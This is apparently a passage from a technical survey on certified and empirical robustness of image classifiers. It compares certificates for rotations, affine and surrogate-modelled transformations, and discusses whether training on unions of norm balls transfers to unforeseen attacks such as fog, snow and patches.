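Certification is slow. On one graphics processor, certifying an ImageNet photograph took 45 seconds against brightness changes, 39 minutes against rotation, and 58 minutes against rotation combined with brightness changes and ℓ2 noise. Combining rotation with scaling would need a grid over both parameters, and a grid with 556 values of each would require smoothing about 309,000 images. Li and colleagues note that the theory covers such combinations, but their experiments include at most one transformation that requires interpolation.

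### Affine transformations in one ball

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, do certify rotation, scaling and translation together. They describe any affine change of an image by six numbers, add Gaussian noise to all six, and get a certified ball in this six-dimensional space. A rotation by θ with scale factor s and a translation of length t is at a distance of

√(2 + 2s² − 4s·cos θ + t²)

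from the unchanged image, where half the image's width counts as 1. For rotations up to 10°, scale factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts of about 4 pixels on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR-10, the largest distance is 0.503. They certified 79.8% of MNIST images and 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius.

The theorem assumes that the attacker's parameters and the random noise are added together before the image is resampled, so interpolation happens only once. This fits an attacker who controls the settings of a simulator. If an attacker instead submits an image file that is already rotated, the classifier has to resample it a second time, and the certificate does not account for the resulting error. Affine parameters also do not add up in practice. Enlarging an image by 20% and then by 10% scales it by a factor of 1.32, whereas adding the parameters gives 1.3.

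Alfarra and colleagues say that their figures are not directly comparable with those of TSS. For CIFAR-10 rotations of ±10°, they certified 91.8%, against 70.6% for TSS. Some of this difference must come from leaving out the second interpolation, since that interpolation forces TSS to use pixel noise.

### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur and pixelation are not resolvable, and TSS would need a new bound for each. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation. This surrogate encodes the parameter θ and the image x separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into an image:

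τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

The smoothed classifier adds noise of standard deviation σ₁ to the parameter and noise of standard deviation σ₂ to the summed code. With a linear F₁, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p)/M*, where M* is the largest value of

√(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

over the parameter range. D measures how far the surrogate is from being resolvable. If D is zero, the radius is σ₁Φ⁻¹(p), as for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, a D of 0.1 reduces the radius by 11%, and a D of 0.5 by 63%.

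On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 44.6% of images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. TSS certified a higher percentage than their method on the two transformations for which TSS has a dedicated bound, with 70.6% against 65.6% for rotations of ±10° and 58.8% against 54.3% for scaling of ±30%.

Because the surrogate is only an approximation, Hao and colleagues correct their results for its error. They prove that if its output is always within ε of the true image, the radius shrinks by at most a factor of 1 − Aε, where A depends on the surrogate. But measuring the error on sample images does not prove that it stays below ε everywhere. M* also comes from a search, so the radius can be too large, as with UniCR. The theorem allows θ to have several components, so one could train a surrogate on a combination such as zoom blur with rotation.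 Apart from brightness with contrast, the published tests use one transformation at a time.

### Rotation without interpolation

The leftover radius is smaller than R only because images are stored on a grid. Molecules and laser scans are often stored as point clouds, which are lists of coordinates that can be rotated without resampling. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, study classifiers for such data that give the same answer for every rotated copy of an input. They prove that the classifier keeps this property after smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions. So if the smoothed classifier has a certified ℓ2 radius r at a point cloud X, it gives the same answer for every X′ that can be rotated to within r of X. An attacker who rotates the cloud by any angle must still add a perturbation of size at least r to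 change the answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is the full 1.16.

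## Whether covering a union protects against unforeseen attacks

Every certificate described so far covers a perturbation set chosen in advance, but attackers can use perturbations outside that set. An unforeseen attack uses a perturbation type that was not considered in training or certification. One reason to certify a union is the hope that a network with guarantees against three types will also be more robust to a fourth.

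### Containment and transfer

A certificate covers a new attack only if every image the attack can produce lies inside the certified set. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 ≈ 0.031. An attacker who changes the contrast by up to 1% and the brightness by up to 0.001 can shift each pixel value by at most 0.011, so the certificate covers this attack even if nobody anticipated it.

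Most attacks outside the ℓp norms change an image by more than the certified radii allow. A 2×2 patch attack repaints a square of four pixels. On a colour image this changes twelve values by up to 1 each, so the ℓ1 size can reach 12 and the ℓ2 size about 3.5. Researchers usually certify radii of around 1 for ℓ1 and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. A 1° rotation moves the corner pixels by almost 0.4 of a pixel's width, and at a sharp edge that changes their values by far more than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

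A union contains more images than any of its members, and certificates for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls also imply some robustness in every norm between them. But all of these extra images are close to the original in some norm. A network can resist attacks outside this set only if the features it learned for one kind of noise happen to resist another. Certificates don't guarantee this, so researchers have to test each attack separately after training, because a network that resists rotation may still fail against fog.

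### Rotations after training on norm balls

Jiang and colleagues ran such tests on CURE, their certified training method for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. They computed geometric certificates for the CIFAR-10 networks trained at the larger radii (8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2), using FGV, the fast interval verifier of Yang and colleagues. The last row below shows FGV's results for networks that Yang and colleagues trained directly for each set of transformations with CGT.

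| Training | Average of the three tests | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | Scale ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 28.1% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 12.2% | 36.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CURE-Joint | 34.9% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 28.2% |
| CURE-Max | 32.0% | 33.7% | 39.0% | 23.3% |
| CURE-Random | 34.1% | 35.1% | 40.9% | 26.2% |
| CURE-Scratch | 32.9% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
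| CGT | 52.2% | 63.2% | 51.0% | 42.3% |

Training on two norms helps here. CURE-Joint gains 6.8 points on average over ℓ∞ training, a little over a quarter of the gap between ℓ∞ training and CGT. But CURE-Scratch, which has the best union certified accuracy (26.3%, against 21.4% for CURE-Joint), certified fewer images than CURE-Joint on all three geometric tests. Bound alignment and gradient projection, the two techniques that raised the union accuracy, seem to add little for rotations beyond what the plain sum of the two losses gives.

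The network trained with the ℓ2 loss has the most certificates for rotations of up to 10° but none for rotations of up to 2° with a slight shear. The missing certificates probably reflect loose bounds in verification more than fragile predictions. FGV can split the range of one parameter into extremely narrow pieces, but with two or four parameters the pieces have to be wider. The ℓ2 loss used boxes of only a hundred-thousandth of the radius, compared with 70% for the ℓ∞ loss. Training on such small boxes is close to ordinary adversarial training, so the network did not learn to keep its IBP bounds tight over wider boxes.

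The same doubt applies to CURE's gains. A network can certify more rotated images because it is more robust to rotation or because FGV's bounds on it are tighter. Jiang and colleagues favour the first explanation, on the grounds that ℓp-bounded changes can approximate many other changes. In support, they compared output bounds with those of CGT networks and found more overlap for CURE-Scratch than for ℓ∞ training (0.28 against 0.14 for rotations of ±10°, and 0.89 against 0.79 for the four-parameter set). But overlap would be expected under either explanation. Attacking the same networks with rotations would be a better way to distinguish the two explanations.

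On MNIST, the best version of CURE was CURE-Scratch, and it barely improved on ℓ∞ training. Averaged over four sets of transformations, CURE-Scratch certified 64.0% of the images, compared with 63.4% for ℓ∞ training and 61.5% for CURE-Max. CGT averaged 93.2% on the same four sets. The gap between CURE-Scratch and CGT was largest for translations of up to two pixels, where CURE-Scratch certified 24.3% and CGT 89.8%.

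### Patches

For 2×2 patches, Jiang and colleagues used a patch certifier from earlier work:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CURE-Random | 16.0% | 72.8% |
| CURE-Scratch | 10.1% | 77.4% |
| CURE-Joint | 0.2% | 68.5% |
| CURE-Max | 0.1% | 65.8% |
| ℓ∞ only | 0% | 68.9% |
| ℓ2 only | 0% | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks in this table at radii of 1/255 for ℓ∞ and 36/255 for ℓ2, much smaller than those used for the networks in the geometric test. The two CIFAR-10 gains in the paper's abstract, 6.8 points for geometric changes and 16.0 for patches, therefore come from different networks.

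The 16.0% is also hard to interpret. CURE-Joint weighted the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses equally, and CURE-Random assigned images to one or the other at random, so on average the two methods minimize the same loss up to a constant factor. Yet one network certified 16.0% of the images and the other 0.2%. Since their training objectives match, this gap more likely reflects large variation in patch certificates between training runs on CIFAR-10. Crediting the union with the gain would require several runs of each method.

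### From geometry back to norms

Transfer in the opposite direction is weaker. Jiang and colleagues took three CIFAR-10 networks trained with CGT and certified them for norm balls at the smaller radii (2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1):

| CGT training set | ℓ∞ | Union of the three norms |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10° | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 32.2% | 18.1% |
| Scale, rotation, contrast and brightness | 33.2% | 21.5% |

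CURE reached 61.2% for this union, but it had been trained for the same balls. Comparing each kind of transfer with direct training is fairer. Norm-trained networks got about two thirds of the way to CGT's geometric figures, while geometrically trained networks got at most about a third of the way to CURE's norm figure. Even this comparison is rough, because the radii and verifiers differ. The paper also lists the same ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracies, 22.8% and 38.0%, for all three CGT networks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error.

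Training on a norm ball plausibly helps more against small rotations than training on rotations helps against norm-bounded perturbations. A rotation has one free parameter, so a network can learn to resist it while remaining sensitive to nearly every other direction in a space of 3072 pixel values. Training on a norm ball has to deal with all of those directions, including the one in which a small rotation moves the image.

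### A language model without certificates

Jiang and colleagues also applied CURE to BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. CURE perturbed the model's internal representation of the text. Certifying a model of this size was infeasible, so they measured accuracy under two attacks that swap words for near-synonyms, PWWS and TextFooler. Accuracy was 28.4% under PWWS and 17.6% under TextFooler with CURE-Scratch, 16.8% and 9.4% with ℓ∞ training, and 14.6% and 12.4% with FLAT, an adversarial training method designed for text.

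The improvement over the other methods is clear, but these are empirical robust accuracies, so a stronger attack could lower them. With two classes, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% under any attack.

### Testing against many new attacks

Studies of adversarial training have tested transfer on far more perturbation types than studies of certified training have. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and attacked them in eight ways. Besides the three norms, they used an elastic warp of the image, changes to its JPEG-compressed form, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a texture of short stripes). An optimizer adjusts each attack to the network. In the snow attack, for example, it adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes.

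A network's score against an attack is its accuracy, summed over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the same sum for the best networks trained against that attack. This allows comparison between attacks of different strength. The unforeseen score is the average over ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. An ordinarily trained network had an unforeseen score of 14.0.

They then trained networks jointly on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks with the "max" strategy, which allows a direct test of whether a union protects better than its members:

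| Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2), in units of 1/255 | ℓ∞ only | ℓ2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 300 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| 2, 600 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| 4, 1200 | 42.3 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| 8, 2400 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| 16, 4800 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Adding ℓ2 attacks to ℓ∞ training improves robustness to unforeseen attacks by up to 13 points, while adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training improves it by at most one point and doubles the computation. This evidence suggests that training on the union protects against unforeseen attacks about as well as training on the better norm alone, so choosing the right norm matters more than covering both.

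The ℓ∞ column also shows that robustness to unforeseen attacks can fall as robustness to a known attack rises. As the training radius increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the network's score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but its score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

### ImageNet-UA

A larger team rewrote this work in 2023 under the same title. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduces nineteen attacks outside the ℓp norms and uses eight of them in a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which reports average accuracy over the eight. Some of the attacks imitate wood grain, kaleidoscope patterns or the colour glitches of a corrupted file. People labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, so the attacks mostly leave the content recognizable.

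For a ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at radius 5 again gave the highest average, at 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for ℓ∞ training at 8/255 and 1.6% for ordinary training.

The revised paper is more favourable to unions than the original. Meta Noise Generation (MNG), a method that trains against a union of ℓp balls, averaged 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a jump from 21.4%, the result for an ℓ2-trained network. That baseline is weak, with a clean accuracy of 95.5%, almost the same as an ordinary network's, which suggests that adversarial training had hardly affected it. An ℓ∞-trained network averaged 39.8% in the same comparison, and an ℓ2-trained network in another of the paper's experiments reached 45.8%. MNG's advantage over the best of these single-norm networks is about five points.

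Training on more data does equally well. When the team trained on a single norm with a set of generated images a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10, the average was 51.2% for ℓ2 and 51.5% for ℓ∞. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 95.2% for the ℓ2 network and 92.4% for the ℓ∞ network, compared with 88.9% for the MNG network.

DINOv2, a large vision model with no adversarial training, scored highest on ImageNet-UA, at 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓp robustness is not necessary for robustness to new attacks. In their appendix, however, DINOv2's accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 was 15.3% under a PGD attack and zero under stronger attacks. An ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All eight benchmark attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high. ConvNeXt-V2, another model without adversarial training, supports the conclusion better, since PGD alone reduced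 its accuracy to zero under ℓ∞ noise and it still averaged 19.2% on the benchmark.

### Bounding what a person would notice

A defender can try to describe every change that leaves an image looking the same, instead of listing perturbation types. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) estimates how different two images look to a person by measuring how far apart their hidden-layer activations are in an image classifier. It then trains on the worst image within a given perceptual distance, whatever combination of shifts, colour changes and noise produces it.

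In principle this set contains many attacks nobody has named. In practice the gain has been small. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, Kaufmann and colleagues measured these averages for ResNet-50 networks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| ℓ2, radius 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
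| PAT with variation regularization | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT beats the ℓ2 network by 1.2 points and has better clean accuracy. Variation regularization adds another 3.3 points. It penalizes the largest distance between the network's outputs for any two perturbed versions of the same image. Kang and colleagues' joint training on two norms gained 0.2 points over the best ℓ2 network, using the same 100 classes and architecture but a different score. Both improvements over ℓ2 training are modest compared with what ℓ2 training alone provides.

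PAT also provides no obvious way to obtain a reliable certificate. Its perturbation set depends on a second neural network, so even a proof for the whole set would cover a new attack only if the attacked image were close to the original as measured by that network.

### When fewer unknowns remain

If nobody can list all attacks in advance, a defender can plan to update the network as new ones appear. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* sets two limits on error for this goal. The network may have a fairly high error against a new attack at first, but after a fixed grace period its error over all known attacks must be back below a lower limit.

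The method rests on a bound for the gap between two attacks. Let L₁ and L₂ be a network's expected losses under them. For each training image, find the furthest that each attack can move the vector of class scores, and call the averages over all images D₁ and D₂. Then, with high probability,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M(D₁ + D₂) + a term that shrinks as the number of images grows,

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. An earlier theorem by Dai and colleagues (2022) gave a similar bound but required the new attack's perturbation set to contain the old one's. This version needs no relation between the two.

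If the second attack is unforeseen, D₂ is unknown, and training can only reduce D₁. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee robustness against the new attack. (A network that always returned the same scores would have D₁ = D₂ = 0 and no gap, but it would be useless.) The regularizer based on the theorem, ALR, adds to the loss the largest distance that the known attack can move the scores.

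In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender first knows only ℓ2 attacks, then learns about StAdv (small shifts of pixels), ℓ∞ noise and ReColor (smooth changes of colour), in that order. After each discovery, the network trains for ten more epochs on all the attacks known so far. The table gives its accuracy under each attack:

| Attacks used in training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
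|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, without ALR | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| ℓ2 | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| ℓ2 and StAdv | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| All four | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks withstood all four types on 31.3% of the images, nearly as many as after training on all of them. The third row shows that covering another type can make a network less robust to unforeseen attacks. When the defender added StAdv, accuracy against ℓ∞ noise, which was still unforeseen at that point, fell by more than half, and so did accuracy against the union.

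The increase from 2.1% to 48.2% against StAdv deserves some scepticism because it was measured with a 20-step gradient-based attack, and gradient masking made this kind of test unreliable on MNIST. The increase also depends on the strength of the regularizer. Another ℓ2-trained network, regularized at half the strength, reached only 17.4%.

The approach is reasonably fast. The whole sequence took 26.9 hours, while "max" training on all four attacks from scratch took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4% against the union. On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results.

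### Averages and worst cases

Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks usually report average accuracy across attacks, which overstates how often a network withstands all of them. The same paper tested CIFAR-10 networks on twelve attacks: the four above and the eight from ImageNet-UA. An ℓ∞-trained network had an average accuracy of 48.7% but withstood all twelve attacks on only 1.3% of the images. The best regularizer in the comparison, which penalizes changes in the scores under random uniform noise, raised these figures to 51.6% and 8.4%. But clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0%, and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 51.0% to 40.6%.

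Against an attacker who can choose among twelve attack types, the best of these networks is right on less than 10% of CIFAR-10 images. A classifier that gives every image the same label would do better, since it is right on 10% under any attack. The paper cites a 2023 benchmark, MultiRobustBench, for the similar finding that defences aimed at unforeseen attacks don't reach high robustness across attack types.

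### What ℓp certificates are worth

A certificate implies little beyond its own set, so researchers disagree about whether ℓp certificates are worth the effort. Mangal and colleagues, who had shown that cascades of certified classifiers can be unsound, defended ℓp certificates in the 2023 paper *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They regard resistance to ℓp-bounded attacks as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, because faint noise is one of the things a real attacker can add, and a model that fails under it is not secure whatever else it resists. They also argue that certificates end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the previous defence.

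Jiang and colleagues cite this paper for a stronger claim, that ℓp robustness is the "bedrock" of robustness to other changes. The evidence above supports the requirement much better than this claim. ConvNeXt-V2 has some resistance to new attacks despite having no ℓ∞ robustness, and increasing an ℓ∞ training radius can make a network more vulnerable to snow and fog.

*Position* makes the case against, arguing that today's certificates may amount to "security theater". One reason is that a certificate cannot show whether an input has already been attacked, since wrong answers can be certified too. The paper gives the extreme example of a randomized classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing would certify all of its answers, even though most would be wrong.

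This is correct, but it matters less than it may seem if the attacker stays within the certified radius. If a received image is certified at radius r, the classifier gives the same answer on every image within r of it, including the original the attacker started from. The attack therefore hasn't changed the answer, and if the answer is wrong, it was also wrong on the original. *Position* accepts that the guarantee holds for an attacker known to be bounded in this way, but whether one ever knows that remains in dispute.

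The argument from coverage is stronger here, because an attacker needs only one successful perturbation and may choose the norm. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.009, or 2.3/255. It gives no useful protection against rotation, for which pixel distance is a poor measure of how visible or difficult an attack is. *Position* itself calls for research that maximizes coverage instead of the radius in one norm. Union certificates partly address this problem, but they don't address perturbation types outside the union.

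*Position* also warns that certificates can help an attacker. Someone who can read an image's certified radius knows that a successful perturbation must be larger than that radius, and can skip searching within it. The paper proposes showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Finally, *Position* warns that if a supplier advertises "guaranteed" robustness, the buyer may drop other precautions, and the system may end up less secure than one without certificates. It argues that partial protection is an improvement only if users understand how partial it is. It supports this concern by analogy with differential privacy, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. It offers no observations of people who deploy certified models, so the risk is credible but its size is not yet known. A supplier could reduce the risk by stating the perturbation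 set next to every certified accuracy.

Someone who has reason to expect rotated images would do much better to certify against rotation than to rely on transfer from training on a union of norms. CURE-Joint, which was trained on such a union, classifies 51.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 35.0% against rotations of up to 10°. The CGT network trained for those rotations classifies 80.5% correctly and certifies 63.2%.
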